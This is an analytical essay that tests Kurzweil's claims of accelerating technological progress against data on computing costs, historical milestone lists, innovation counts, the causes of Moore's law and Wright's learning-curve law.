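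Three years is a short period, and progress within it was uneven. Performance per dollar rose by only 6 percent a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. A longer comparison makes it unlikely that this jump returned progress to Kurzweil's curve. Nvidia's GB300, which went on sale in 2025, is about 37 times as cost-effective as its P100 of 2016, whereas the formula predicts an improvement of more than 700-fold over those nine years. Even if neural networks ran as well on 4-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones, the extra factor of four would raise the gain only to about 150-fold.

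The 37-fold gain also implies a doubling time of about 1.7 years. According to AI Impacts, Sandberg and the philosopher Nick Bostrom estimated in 2008 that instructions per second per dollar grew tenfold every 5.6 years, which gives the same doubling time. The three figures measure different things, so their close agreement is partly luck. Still, they fit a constant doubling time much better than one that has fallen below a year.

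A former chip designer who commented on the forum post saw an outright slowdown, estimating from Wikipedia figures that a hundredfold improvement took six years from 1997, nine from 2003 and eleven from 2012. The selection of machines is rough, but the implied doubling times lengthen from about 0.9 to 1.4 to 1.7 years, whereas Kurzweil's shorten.

If the 1.7-year doubling time continues, $1,000 will buy 10^16 8-bit operations per second around the end of 2035, twelve years later than Kurzweil predicted. A new kind of hardware could make that happen sooner, and he would expect one to appear. The forum post makes the same argument and attributes the slower growth to a single paradigm levelling off. But a law that allows pauses of any length between paradigms would be compatible with almost any historical record of computing power.

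Meanwhile, spending, the cause that Kurzweil's equations rely on, has grown quickly. In Epoch AI's table, quarterly spending on AI chips rose sixteenfold, from about $3.8 billion at the start of 2023 to $60 billion at the end of 2025. If those chips stood for all computing, then under his equations the growth rate of performance per dollar would also have risen sixteenfold. But the average pace since 2023 is about the same as over the nine years from the P100 to the GB300. The jump in mid-2024 fits the equations only superficially, because it followed the release of a new chip generation.

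This comparison is loose, because AI chips are only part of computing and money spent today may improve only the chips of several years from now. But if spending has risen for a long time while the doubling time has stayed the same, then the feedback exponent must be below 1, and growing effort has compensated for the weaker feedback.

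## Lists of historical milestones as evidence of acceleration

Computing power is measured in units, so anyone can check Kurzweil's formula for it against price lists. He also claims that technology as a whole accelerates, as biological evolution did before it, but technological progress as a whole has no natural unit. He supports this claim with lists of milestones in the history of life and technology, in which the intervals between events get shorter. Before looking for a cause, one should ask whether the intervals really shrank or only appear to have shrunk because of how people compile such lists.

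### What the chart plots

The best-known chart in *The Singularity Is Near* covers events from the origin of life to the personal computer. The horizontal axis shows how many years ago each event happened, with the distant past on the left. The vertical axis shows the number of years until the next event. The points fall along a nearly straight line, which slopes down to the right because the earliest events are up to billions of years apart and the latest are only decades apart or less.

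Both axes are logarithmic, so each step multiplies the number of years by ten. If an ordinary axis one metre long covered the 15.5 billion years of the longest lists, the 5,000 years since the invention of writing would take up less than a thousandth of a millimetre. The gaps between milestones vary just as widely. A logarithmic scale makes everything visible, but it gives the past century as much room as the period from 10 million to a billion years ago.

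The data came largely from Theodore Modis, a physicist and forecaster who became one of Kurzweil's critics. *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen* (Modis 2012) describes how he pooled 302 events from fifteen lists, sorted them into time buckets of logarithmic width and found 28 clusters. Each cluster became one "canonical" milestone, whose date is generally the average of its events' dates. The milestone dated 50 years before 2000, for example, combines DNA, the transistor, nuclear energy, the Second World War, the Cold War and Sputnik. Averaging also shifts some dates, and it places the asteroid that killed the dinosaurs at 55 million years ago, about ten million years too recent.

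Grouping inventions into logarithmic buckets also affects the number of milestones, because a bucket covers thousands of years in the Stone Age but only a few decades in modern times. Two inventions a thousand years apart can therefore merge into one milestone if they are old enough, but would count separately if they were recent.

### How a steady history can look like an accelerating one

Suppose that one important event happens every 10 years, with no acceleration at all. Someone who draws up a list today knows the recent events well and the older ones less and less. She keeps the events that are 10, 20, 40 and 80 years old, and so on, doubling the age each time. The list then looks like this:

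| Age of listed event (years) | Gap to next listed event (years) | Events left out in between |
|---|---|---|
| 1,280 | 640 | 63 |
| 640 | 320 | 31 |
| 320 | 160 | 15 |
| 160 | 80 | 7 |
| 80 | 40 | 3 |
| 40 | 20 | 1 |
| 20 | 10 | 0 |

Each gap is half the age of the event before it, so the gaps form a straight falling line on Kurzweil's axes. Plotting all 128 events would have given a flat line at 10 years.

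Modis's milestones closely resemble this example. In the exponential curve he fitted to them, each gap is about 47 percent as long as the previous one, compared with 50 percent in the table. Either forgetting or real acceleration could produce this pattern, so we can't tell from the chart which one did.

Some points on the plot are also impossible, because the gap between an event and its successor can't exceed the event's age. An event 50 years old, for example, can't have a successor that came 200 years later. Recent events will therefore have short gaps whatever happened in history.

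Kurzweil argues for double exponential growth, but the straight line implies hyperbolic growth. If each gap between milestones is a fixed fraction of the one before, infinitely many milestones occur before a finite date. On an axis of "years before the present", a line where the gap is a fixed fraction of the age also puts that date at the present, whenever the list is made. Someone who made a list in 1900 and forgot older events at the same rate would have found history converging on 1900.

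Old lists of milestones would make a good test of whether the acceleration is real or only appears because people forget older events. If it is real, the gaps between milestones on a list from 1900 should shrink only to several decades, because the closely spaced milestones of the twentieth century had not yet happened. If forgetting is responsible, the gaps just before 1900 should be as short as those just before 2000 on a modern list.

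Modis raises the same doubt in an afterthought to his chapter. An acquaintance had told him he should have included Facebook because it was as important as the internet, and he wondered whether Edison, or people a thousand years from now, would agree. He writes that fading memory by itself "would suffice to explain the exponential pattern of our milestones". That may not be true of the whole chart, since microbes were the only life on Earth for a very long time and the fossil evidence for this doesn't depend on anyone's memory. But the doubt is most serious for the last few thousand years, the part of the chart that concerns technology.

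### Whether fifteen lists are better than one

Kurzweil answers the charge that he picked events to fit a line by arguing that many independently compiled lists show the same trend. This would be a good answer if the lists' errors were independent, because independent errors tend to cancel. Averaging twelve lists would reduce random dating errors to less than a third of their size, but it would not reduce an error that all the lists share. If every compiler records recent events three times as thoroughly as old ones, the average will have the same bias. The compilers may share such biases, because they were mostly modern scientists and scholars with similar educations, looking back from nearly the same date.

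The lists were also not all independent. Modis says in one place that thirteen of them were and in another that twelve were. One list consisted of his own guesses, and he supplied the dates for another, which the Nobel laureate Boyer had provided without them. He admits that the other lists heavily influenced both his guesses and the dates he gave Boyer's list. Another source was an assignment that a biology professor had posted online for his class.

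Carl Sagan's *Cosmic Calendar* is the only list that covers the whole span from the big bang to the twentieth century with its own dates. The others cover shorter periods and concentrate on their authors' own disciplines. A geologist may count an event every hundred million years and a historian one every century. Joining their lists end to end makes the gaps between events shrink where the historian's list begins, even if neither list shows acceleration by itself.

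### Modis's logistic alternative

Modis accepts the milestones for the sake of argument and disputes only the conclusions drawn from them. He thinks natural growth follows a logistic curve, an S-curve on which the growth rate depends both on how much growth has already happened and on how much remains. Such a curve looks exponential at first. When it has reached a fraction p of its ceiling, the exponential that matches its early growth is too high by only p/(1 − p), which is 11 percent when p is 0.10 and 15 percent when p is 0.13. Differences of this size would not be noticeable on a chart that spans ten powers of ten.

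To fit a curve, Modis needed to measure how much change each milestone brought. He defined a milestone's importance as the change it introduced multiplied by the time until the next milestone, and assumed that all milestones are about equally important. The change is then a constant divided by the gap between milestones. Modis calls his units arbitrary, but in the table of forecasts each value is 1 divided by the gap in years, so a milestone followed by a 45-year gap scores about 0.022. His measure of change is therefore the same interval data in another form, not independent evidence that the world changed faster.

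He fitted both an exponential and a bell curve, which describes the rate of change over the life of an S-curve. With 2000 as the present, they gave the following dates for the next milestones:

| Milestone | Exponential fit | Logistic fit |
|---|---|---|
| 29 | 2009 | 2033 |
| 30 | 2015 | 2078 |
| 31 | 2018 | 2146 |
| 32 | 2020 | 2270 |
| 33 | 2021 | 2515 |

On the exponential fit, milestones would arrive every six days by 2022, and the amount of change would become infinite within another year. This did not happen. On the logistic fit, change peaked in the mid-1990s and milestones become rarer after that. Modis conceded that the logistic curve fits only slightly better. He put more weight on the forecasts, and argued in 2012 that no obvious candidate had appeared for the milestone forecast for 2009.

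The failure of one curve doesn't confirm the other, though. Someone making the list today might well include the AI systems of the early 2020s, a decade before the logistic date, and someone else might leave them out. Modis also infers that the universe has roughly another 15 billion years to run, because his curve is symmetric and its midpoint fell in the 1990s. It would be a remarkable coincidence if the midpoint of all change came a few years before he collected his data. The exponential fit reaches infinity about two decades later. Both curves put the turning point of history close to the time when someone made the list, as one would expect if memory had shaped the data.

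Modis's argument is stronger when he uses measured quantities, because his forecasts can be checked against later data. He found that a logistic curve fitted US economic output in constant dollars better than an exponential, with a chi-squared error of 1,112 against 3,250. But he also thought that internet use had reached its ceiling in the United States, at 72 percent of the population, and would level off at 33 percent outside America and the European Union, with about a decade of slow growth before any new wave. Well over half the world's population is now online. A logistic curve fitted to part of a record can mislead about where the ceiling is as much as an exponential misleads by implying that there is no ceiling.

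### Huebner's count of innovations per head

Another physicist, Jonathan Huebner, used a much longer list and found a decline in innovations per person. *A possible declining trend for worldwide innovation* (Huebner 2005) uses 7,198 events since the end of the Dark Ages from Bunch and Hellemans's *The History of Science and Technology* (2004) and divides the number in each year by the world's population. Huebner fitted a modified bell curve to the years from 1453 to 2003. The curve peaks in 1873, although the highest single decade was around 1845. The twentieth century had more innovations than the nineteenth, but population grew faster than the number of innovations.

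As a check, Huebner counted US patents granted to American residents per head of the US population, and found that they peaked in 1916. He also argued that the decline he found was, if anything, understated. For example, the book has 37 separate entries for space shuttle missions, many of which were at most small improvements on the first.

Huebner's count of inventions is a more useful test of Kurzweil's mechanism than the milestone chart because it is divided by population. Huebner reasons that if each invention gives people more to build on, the average person should become more inventive, and the number of inventions per person should rise exponentially. A fall in that number would be evidence against strong feedback even if total invention were increasing.

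The weight of Huebner's evidence depends on how much each event improves technology. In the earlier equation, dy/dt = R × y^a, population can stand for the research effort R. If every event adds the same amount to technology, the number of events per head is y^a, and a fall in that number means that the feedback exponent a is below 0, so better technology slows invention down. If every event improves technology by the same percentage, the number of events per head measures research productivity, which falls whenever a is below 1. We can't tell from Huebner's list which assumption is right, because its entries have no common size. Population is also a poor measure of research effort, and Huebner acknowledges that much of the world's population growth was in poor countries that contributed little to new technology.

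His most quoted figure, that technology had reached 85 percent of its economic limit by 2004, is less well supported than the decline itself. The curve he fitted has a finite area under it, so his model assumes a limit regardless of the data. The 85 percent is just the share of that area that falls before 2004.

John Smart, president of the Acceleration Studies Foundation, replied to both counts. According to *Creative Accounting* (Bailey 2005), patents per head had fallen by half by 1985 and recovered to 75 percent of their peak by 1999, the last year in Huebner's series. Smart added newer figures and found a recovery to 95 percent of the peak. This removes most of the decline, but a rate still slightly below its peak of about 1915 is not evidence of acceleration either.

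Smart also argued that much progress goes unseen. A Model T and a Toyota Prius are both cars, but their technology is very different, and a list that counts "the automobile" once misses the difference. In passages of his review that appear in a forum thread opened by stbalbach (2005), *A Possible Declining Trend for Worldwide Innovation*, he suggests that people who already have enough housing and transport pursue innovations in entertainment, status and social life, which are harder to quantify. This is plausible, but the same argument could explain away a decline in any list. It would be better to measure the hidden progress, for example as fuel used per mile.

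Kurzweil also objected, dismissing Huebner's roughly 7,000 events as an arbitrary list, according to The Kurzweil Library's *Entering a dark age of innovation*. The same objection applies to the 302 events behind Kurzweil's own chart. Agreement between lists doesn't favour Kurzweil either, because Huebner can also point to it. The Adam Smith Institute's *Are we innovating less?* reports that Woodley (2012) found a correlation of 0.865 between Huebner's figures and those in Charles Murray's book *Human Accomplishment*.

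A much larger count of innovations doesn't resolve the dispute. Buera, Kornejew and colleagues (2026), in *Innovation and Development over the (Very) Long Run*, used language models to extract 54,079 innovations, up to 1999, from Wikipedia. Innovations per head rose enormously over the very long run, but they could still have fallen since 1873. In Britain, they stagnated after the First Industrial Revolution. In the United States, they rose steadily for two centuries, including the decades when patents per head fell by half, so the direction of the trend can depend on what is counted, even within one country.

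Buera and colleagues checked their data against patents and found that countries with many Wikipedia innovations per head also had many patent applications per head between 1970 and 1999. This is good evidence that the list represents countries fairly, but it can't show that Wikipedia's editors cover the eighteenth century as thoroughly as the twentieth.

### Which series can support a causal inquiry

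The economist John Quiggin questioned whether "technology" has a single pace. In *Singularity draft review* (2005), a post on the blog Crooked Timber, he notes that his copy of Kurzweil's book took six weeks to arrive from America, as long as a book would have taken to reach his great-grandfather by steamship, while anyone with an internet connection could download shelves of books in minutes. He saw rapid change in computing and communications but very little elsewhere, and thought recent biotechnology had produced nothing comparable to penicillin or the contraceptive pill. A commenter pointed out that publishing contracts had caused the book's delay, which weakens the example, but the contrast between sectors doesn't depend on it.

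Quiggin argued that whether fast progress in one sector speeds up the whole economy depends on the elasticity of demand for computation, which measures how strongly people respond to lower prices. If the price halves and people buy three times as much computing, they spend 50 percent more on it, and the fast-improving sector becomes a larger part of the economy. If they buy only one and a half times as much, they spend 25 percent less, and the sector's contribution to growth fades. Spending stays the same if purchases double, and Quiggin thought the true response was slightly above that. An accurate chart of chip prices could therefore show acceleration while an equally accurate chart of national income shows none.

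The quantities best suited to a causal inquiry are those recorded at the time in a fixed unit, such as the cost of a solar panel per watt, the number of aircraft a factory built or the speed of a processor. They need corrections for inflation and quality, which are disputed, but the recorded price of a computer in 1965 doesn't depend on how well people remember the computer. World population is also usable, because demographers try to count everyone, not just the people who are remembered, though estimates for the distant past are rough. Patent counts are only partly suitable, because they come from contemporary records but also reflect changes in patent law.

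Counts of events chosen by a list's compilers can help to compare places within one period. They can't show whether the pace of progress changed along with a suspected cause, because the compilers' knowledge and interest also differ from period to period. If a list has twice as many inventions after 1950 as before, researchers have to find out whether people invented more or the compilers knew more about those years before concluding that progress sped up.

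## Computer chips and the causes of Moore's law

The number of transistors on a chip is about as good a data series as one could find for studying causes, because manufacturers publish it when they release the chip and it needs no correction for inflation. People have also proposed several quite different causes for its growth: the physics of small transistors, targets shared across the industry, computers that help to design computers, and ever larger research budgets. For a long time, few scholars compared these explanations. Mollick (2006), a history of Moore's law, quotes the sociologist Donald MacKenzie's complaint that economists and sociologists studied the trend's effects but considered its causes outside their fields.

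### What Moore observed

Gordon Moore ran the research laboratories of Fairchild Semiconductor in 1965, three years before he co-founded Intel. His article in *Electronics* magazine that year began with manufacturing costs. A simple chip cost about the same to make however many components it carried, so adding components lowered the cost of each component. But a more complicated chip was more likely to contain a defect that ruined it. Suppose a chip costs $10 to make. If it has 10 components and every chip works, each component costs $1. If it has 100 components and half the chips work, each costs 20 cents. If it has 1,000 components and one chip in 500 works, each costs $5. The cost per component is lowest at some number in between.

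According to the Finnish researcher Tuomi, in *The Lives and Death of Moore's Law*, Moore put this number at about 10 in 1962 and 50 in 1965. Moore then plotted real chips since 1959, concluded that the cheapest number had doubled every year, and forecast chips with 65,000 components by 1975. (The two cost figures alone imply a doubling every 15 or 16 months, which would have given only about 11,000.)

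In 1975 Moore revised the forecast to a doubling about every two years by the end of the decade. He never gave the familiar figure of 18 months, which a colleague at Intel got by combining the two-year doubling with rising clock speeds. Moore's revised forecast was also about the most complex chip rather than the cheapest one. Later writers applied the law to memory chips, then to processors, then to speed. Mollick argues that the law looks like a single accurate prediction only because people kept replacing it with a new one that suited the industry at the time.

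Moore's 1975 chart also has no chips from 1965 to 1968. He explained four years later that it had been hard to find any that came close to the limit of what was possible. The line would have looked much less regular if he had plotted the missing years. His colleague Robert Noyce reprinted the chart in *Science* and *Scientific American* in 1977 without explaining how Moore chose the points.

### The physics of shrinking transistors

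In his 1975 talk Moore also divided the growth since 1959 into parts. Tuomi gives the figures, to which one can add the number of doublings each represents:

| Source of growth, 1959–1975 | Increase in components | Doublings |
|---|---|---|
| Larger chips | 20-fold | 4.3 |
| Finer lines | 32-fold | 5.0 |
| Cleverer circuits and layouts | 100-fold | 6.6 |

Moore calculated the last figure, the contribution of clever design, by dividing the total increase by the other two contributions, and Tuomi thinks he set the total too high. The latest chip on the chart was an Intel memory with 16,384 bits, which Moore plotted at about 32,000 components and then treated as if it had 64,000. Correcting this would cut the contribution of clever design to about 50-fold, which is still the largest of the three.

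Moore thought that designers had almost run out of wasted space to fill. He expected a new kind of memory, the charge-coupled device, to come close to the densest practical layout, after which only larger chips and finer lines could add components. Those two had supplied about nine doublings in 16 years, or one every 1.7 years, and Moore forecast one every two years from then on. He named a condition for the trend, said when that condition would end, and estimated how much the trend would slow, which is much closer to what Popper asked for than anything in Kurzweil's essay.

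The doubling time did lengthen to around two years. Some luck was involved, because charge-coupled memories failed when they turned out to be sensitive to natural background radiation, and the slowdown came almost at once instead of around 1980. Moore also knew what Intel's engineers were working on a year or two before outsiders did. Even so, his forecast was more accurate than an extension of the old curve.

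Finer lines also made transistors faster and reduced their power use. In 1974 Robert Dennard and colleagues at IBM worked out the effect of shrinking every dimension of a transistor and its voltage by the same proportion. If both shrink by 30 percent, each transistor takes up half the area, switches about 1.4 times as fast and uses half the power. Twice as many transistors then fit into the same space without making the chip hotter. This relationship, called Dennard scaling, explains why shrinking transistors made chips both denser and faster for three decades.

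In the mid-2000s, engineers had to stop lowering voltage in step with transistor size, because transistors at very low voltages leak current even when they are switched off. If the voltage stays the same, a transistor that is 30 percent smaller and 1.4 times as fast uses as much power as before. With twice as many transistors in the same space, the chip gives off twice the heat. Manufacturers therefore mostly stopped raising clock speeds. Clock speeds had risen from a few megahertz in the early 1980s to nearly 4 gigahertz by 2005, but the fastest desktop processors reached only about 6 gigahertz over the next two decades.

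The end of Dennard scaling is a rare case in which a proposed cause changed while much else stayed the same. Clock speeds levelled off but transistor counts kept rising, so Dennard scaling helped cause the growth in speed but not the growth in count. Physics determines what engineers gain each time they shrink transistors, but it can't explain why they manage to do so every two or three years.

### Targets and roadmaps

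Shared targets could explain the timing. A machine that draws finer lines is of little use until matching masks and light-sensitive coatings are on sale, so it helps if all the suppliers aim for the same date. In the 1990s the industry began to publish roadmaps with these target dates. The 2001 edition of the International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors, which a worldwide group of experts drew up by consensus, extended to 2016.

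Mollick thinks Moore's law became partly self-fulfilling as firms planned production around it. He also gives a large role to foreign competition. By about 1980 chipmakers had settled on a few standard products and processes, which made it easier for newcomers to enter. Memory chips from different firms are close substitutes, so price mattered most. The industry brought out a new generation with four times the capacity every two or three years, and firms that fell behind lost their customers.

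Targets can't explain growth that was already under way when firms adopted them. Moore said of his 1975 forecast that he didn't think anybody was planning their business around it, so the fastest growth, with a doubling every year, came before anyone treated the law as a target. After firms adopted it, growth was slower but steadier. Mollick plotted 43 memory chips from the late 1970s to the mid-1990s and found that their density doubled about every 26 months. Targets may well account for some of that regularity.

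The official target was also rather vague. Tuomi found that the 2001 roadmap defined Moore's law as a doubling every 18 months but based its near-term forecasts for processors on a doubling every three years. Over a decade, the first rate gives about a hundredfold increase and the second about a tenfold one. However, suppliers worked to the detailed dates rather than to the definition of Moore's law.

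Tuomi denies that Moore's law drove the industry at all, but his own history includes an example of expectations influencing prices. In the early 1960s Noyce promised to sell chips for far less than they cost to make because he expected the cost to fall. The low prices attracted buyers, and large production runs can lower costs, though other industries provide better evidence of that effect.

The industry dropped the international roadmap after its 2015 edition. It is hard to tell from what followed how much the roadmap had mattered, because by then shrinking transistors had become much harder and only a handful of firms could still afford it.

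### Rising research effort

The best-measured candidate is research effort. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) treats growth as the number of researchers multiplied by their productivity. To estimate the number of chip researchers, the paper divides the total research spending of chipmakers and their equipment suppliers by the wage of highly educated workers, which gives the number of researchers the money could hire.

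The American Economic Association's *A dearth of ideas* (2020) explains that Moore's law implies steady growth in chip density of 35 percent a year, compounded continuously. But Bloom and colleagues found that doubling chip density takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. If 18 times the effort produces the same percentage growth, research productivity has fallen to one-eighteenth of what it was.

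They found the same pattern in agriculture and medicine. Yields of maize, soybeans, cotton and wheat grew fairly steadily while spending on seed research rose several-fold. In medicine, research spending grew much faster than the number of new drugs, and the years of life saved per clinical trial on cancer fell. According to the blog Nintil, Böeing and Hünermund (2020) later applied the method outside the United States and also found that ideas were getting harder to find.

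Chips are a mild case of falling research productivity. The number of researchers rose 18-fold over roughly 40 years and 20 doublings of chip density, so each doubling took only about 16 percent more researchers than the one before. Research productivity fell 18-fold while density rose about a millionfold, which gives a feedback exponent of about 0.8. That is well above 0, but below the 1 that exponential growth at constant effort would need.

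With this exponent one can estimate what would have happened in other circumstances. The table starts from the growth rate of the early 1970s and runs for 40 years:

| | Constant research effort | Effort rises 18-fold |
|---|---|---|
| No feedback (exponent 0) | 15-fold | about 80-fold |
| Exponent 0.8 | about 700-fold | about a millionfold |

Feedback with constant effort would have produced nine doublings, and the ninth would have taken almost seven years. So if the estimate is roughly right, better tools alone did not sustain Moore's law. Bloom and colleagues attribute the exponential growth to large increases in effort that offset falling productivity. That is true, but rising effort without feedback would have produced even less progress than feedback with constant effort.

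The 18-fold increase in researchers may overstate the growth in useful effort, because researchers get in each other's way and rival firms pay to solve the same problems. If useful effort rises only with the square root of the number of researchers, it rose about fourfold, and the exponent is 0.9. The exponent stays below 1 as long as additional researchers contribute anything.

Density may also be the wrong output to measure, since chip firms pay people to work on speed, power consumption and new products too. But for research productivity to have stayed constant, any other measure of output would have to be growing 18 times as fast, in percentage terms, as it was in the early 1970s. Even Kurzweil estimates that the doubling time of computing power fell only from three years to one over most of a century.

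Another objection is that percentages are an odd way to count ideas, because going from 2,000 transistors to 4,000 counts as the same achievement as going from 20 million to 40 million. If one counts transistors added, each researcher has become more than 50,000 times as productive. The two descriptions are compatible, since an exponent of 0.8 implies both. The percentage matters to anyone who wants to know whether the doublings will continue.

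I think the most serious doubt is whether the additional researchers were "required". Firms may have hired them because chips had become a huge business and they could afford to. Research effort kept rising throughout the decades the figures cover, so the figures don't show how much falling budgets would have slowed the growth in chip density.

### Computers that help to design computers

Kurzweil illustrates his own mechanism with computer design. He notes that engineers designed the first computers with pencil and paper and built them with screwdrivers and wire, whereas designers now set some high-level parameters and software works out twelve levels of intermediate design. He says this makes designing a computer much faster. That is surely true for a computer of a given complexity, but he doesn't quantify the speedup.

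We can't get that figure from the feedback exponent, because an exponent of 0.8 covers every way in which the level already reached makes the next step easier, and some of these don't involve software. For example, Moravec's multiplying innovations would produce exponential growth even if engineers did all their design work by hand.

Moore's division of the growth into parts comes closer, because one part, clever circuits and layouts, includes computer-aided design. But that part also includes better ways of isolating components from each other and the switch to memory chips, whose simple repeating cells are easy to design. His figures therefore don't show how much of the 50-fold or 100-fold gain came from software.

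Tuomi describes a curve that Moore published in 1979 for the labour needed to define and design chips. The hours were growing exponentially. With pay and other costs rising by 10 percent a year, the cost of design doubled every two years, which implies that hours grew by about 29 percent a year. Components on the leading chips were then increasing by about 41 percent a year. If both figures refer to the same chips, the number of components designed per hour of work rose by about 10 percent a year, which was too little to stop design costs from growing. Software accounts for some of that gain, along with simpler layouts and more experienced engineers.

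In the late 1960s, design was the bottleneck. Factories could make chips more complex than anyone knew how to use, and customers wanted hundreds of different ones in tiny quantities. On Kurzweil's account, better design tools would have solved this problem. According to Moore, the industry avoided the problem rather than solving it, by making calculators and memory chips, which sold in large numbers and took little design work.

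None of these figures isolates the effect of the tools. Isolating it would require comparing teams that designed similar chips with different generations of software, or comparing firms that adopted a new tool early with rivals that adopted it later. Without such a comparison, the loop is plausible, but its size is unknown.

### Tuomi's challenge and Kurzweil's answer

Tuomi disputed the data as well as the explanations. He claimed that Moore's law has no end in sight "simply because it never accurately described developments in microelectronics". By his figures, the number of transistors on Intel processors doubled about every 22 months in the first decade after 1971, about every 33 months after the 80386 was introduced, and about every 54 months across the Pentium, Pentium Pro and Pentium II families. Some of the increases had little to do with better processors. In 1998 Intel released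 a Celeron chip with 7.5 million transistors and, a few months later, a version with 19 million. The extra transistors were for memory that had previously sat on separate chips.

Tuomi shows convincingly that the growth was irregular and that the 18-month version of Moore's law is wrong. But the claim that the law never held is too strong. Intel's processors went from 2,250 transistors in 1971 to 42 million in 2000, doubling about every two years on average, as Moore had forecast in 1975.

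He also disputed the idea that the industry grew by its own momentum. He argued that exponential growth implies a system whose growth depends only on its current state, like money in a savings account. But the chip industry hit its limits several times, and each time new demand rescued it: calculators, then minicomputers and mainframes, then the IBM PC with Microsoft's software, then the web. Kling, in *The Pessimist*, concludes that progress in computing responds to demand and does not arise from technology alone.

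The savings account is a poor analogy, since growing effort can produce the same curve without any feedback. Kurzweil could reply that calculators and personal computers existed only because chips had become cheap. That would still be a feedback loop, but it would run through customers' money rather than engineers' tools. This is the second of Kurzweil's two loops, and the industry's history supports it rather better than the first.

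In his 2001 essay, Kurzweil considered the number of transistors too narrow a measure. He preferred computing speed per dollar because it also captures improvements in computer architecture, such as processing several instructions at once.

Tuomi thought that prices also fell too slowly. In the studies he cites, which correct for quality, desktop computer prices fell by about 18 percent a year from 1976 to 1989, 34 percent from 1989 to 1994 and 41 percent from 1994 to 1999. He converts these rates into halving times of about 50, 28 and 24 months, but the correct times are about 42, 20 and 16 months. He apparently treated each fall as a rise of the same percentage. So by the late 1990s prices were halving in less than 18 months, and the halving times had shortened, as Kurzweil's law predicts.

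This result depends on how economists correct for quality, so it doesn't settle the matter in Kurzweil's favour. Another estimate that Tuomi cites has prices falling by only 17 percent a year from 1995 to 2000, a rate at which they take almost four years to halve. Kling points out how much such differences matter for long-range forecasts like Kurzweil's. A millionfold improvement takes 30 years if computing power doubles every 18 months, and 60 if it doubles every three years.

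### Computing before the chip

Kurzweil's strongest argument against all chip-specific causes is that computing improved before chips existed, under the four earlier paradigms he identifies. In the Computer History Museum's *Ray Kurzweil Interview* (2009), he describes how manufacturers kept shrinking vacuum tubes until they could no longer maintain the vacuum. Dennard scaling did not apply to tubes, and nobody in 1940 was following a semiconductor roadmap, so neither can have driven progress over the whole century.

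But the argument rules out more than Kurzweil intends. By his own account, engineers designed the first computers with pencil and paper, so the use of computers to design computers can't explain the first half of his record either. Relays came from telephone exchanges and vacuum tubes from radio, and calculating machines had no part in inventing them. He could appeal to a broader loop, in which any technology helps with the next, but that is even harder to measure. It may also be that several causes followed one another and none was at work for the whole century.

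The early progress may not have been continuous with the later progress. The economist William Nordhaus, whose data on the cost of computing go back to clerks who calculated by hand, found a major break around the Second World War, with slow progress before it and rapid progress after. Kurzweil says in the interview that the Great Depression and the world wars had no visible effect on the curve, but his doubling time of three years for 1910 to 1950 hides this break by averaging across it.

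The break is ambiguous evidence about the cause. Governments suddenly paid for machines to crack codes and calculate the paths of shells, which supports an explanation based on demand and research effort. Engineers also replaced relays with vacuum tubes, which switch about a thousand times faster, and this supports an explanation based on luck, since the tubes were already available from radio. Because the money and the tubes arrived together, the series doesn't show how much each contributed.

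The causes of denser chips do not necessarily explain cheaper computing, since the two trends changed in opposite directions. In Nordhaus's later figures, computing power per dollar grew far more slowly in the 1960s and 1970s, which included the years of Moore's annual doubling, than after 1980, when the doubling had slowed to about every two years. Part of the reason may be that chips took time to replace other parts in computers, and that personal computers later brought mass production and price competition.

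### Chips up to 2026

Kurzweil expected Moore's law to end no later than 2019, when transistor features would be a few atoms wide. In the 2009 interview, he put the end at around 2020, when features would measure about four nanometres, and expected three-dimensional, self-organizing molecular circuits to take over.

Neither has quite happened. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC began volume production with what it calls a 2-nanometre process at the end of 2025, but such names long ago stopped referring to any length on the chip. Neighbouring wires are still roughly 20 nanometres apart. Manufacturers have changed the shape of the transistor and now stack memory chips, but they still make processors by drawing patterns on flat silicon.

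Transistor counts have kept up surprisingly well. Nvidia's H100 of 2022 has 80 billion transistors, compared with 42 million on the Pentium 4 of 2000, which is again a doubling every two years. But the H100 is also nearly four times as large, so density doubled only about every two and a half years. Chips have little room to grow further, because the machines that print the patterns can't expose a much larger area at once. Nvidia's Blackwell processor of 2024 reached 208 billion transistors by joining two chips.

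Progress is also uneven. Between TSMC's 5-nanometre and 3-nanometre processes, the logic circuits on a processor shrank, but the cells of its fast memory hardly did. Meanwhile, chip factories have kept getting more expensive. Tuomi noted that a new one cost $2 billion in 2002, and a leading one now costs around ten times as much.

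## Falling costs of aircraft, ships and solar panels as production grows

In the chip industry, the better-supported of Kurzweil's two loops depended on customers, whose money paid for the next generation of chips. The same loop may operate in any industry where firms get better at making a product as they produce more of it. Workers and engineers learn from each unit, so costs fall. Lower prices attract buyers, production grows, and firms learn faster. This loop is easier to test than most because firms count what they make, and governments sometimes order huge quantities for reasons largely unrelated to price.

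The American aeronautical engineer Theodore Wright published the first well-known measurements in 1936. As *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory* (2016) points out, he studied only improvements in manufacturing a fixed design, not new designs. Wright's law is the regularity that unit cost falls by a fixed percentage each time cumulative production doubles:

c = c1 × Z^(−w)

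Here Z is the number of units made so far, c1 is the cost of the first, and w measures how fast costs fall as Z grows. *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?* (Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer, 2020) gives Wright's figure for aircraft as a 20 percent fall in cost each time Z doubles, which makes w about 0.32. If the first aircraft takes 100,000 hours of labour, the second takes 80,000, the fourth 64,000 and the hundredth about 23,000.

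If each doubling of cumulative output cuts costs by the same percentage, steady production makes costs fall more and more slowly. A factory that builds 100 aircraft a year doubles its cumulative output in the second year, but the next doubling takes two years and the one after that takes four. Costs fall by a constant percentage each year only if production grows exponentially, and that percentage rises only if production's growth rate also rises.

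### Why the cost curve doesn't identify the cause

Devendra Sahal, who studied technological change, showed in 1979 that Wright's law and a plain time trend can produce the same curve. Suppose cumulative production grows exponentially at a rate g, so that Z = e^(g × t). Putting this into Wright's law gives

c = c1 × e^(−w × g × t)

which is an exponential fall over time. If production doubles every two years and costs fall 20 percent per doubling, costs fall about 11 percent a year. Someone who believes that costs fall 11 percent a year regardless of production would draw exactly the same line.

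The two explanations predict different costs only when production stops growing exponentially. If the firms in this example held output constant for ten years, costs would still fall by 67 percent under the time trend but by only 38 percent under Wright's law, because cumulative production would go through just over two doublings instead of five.

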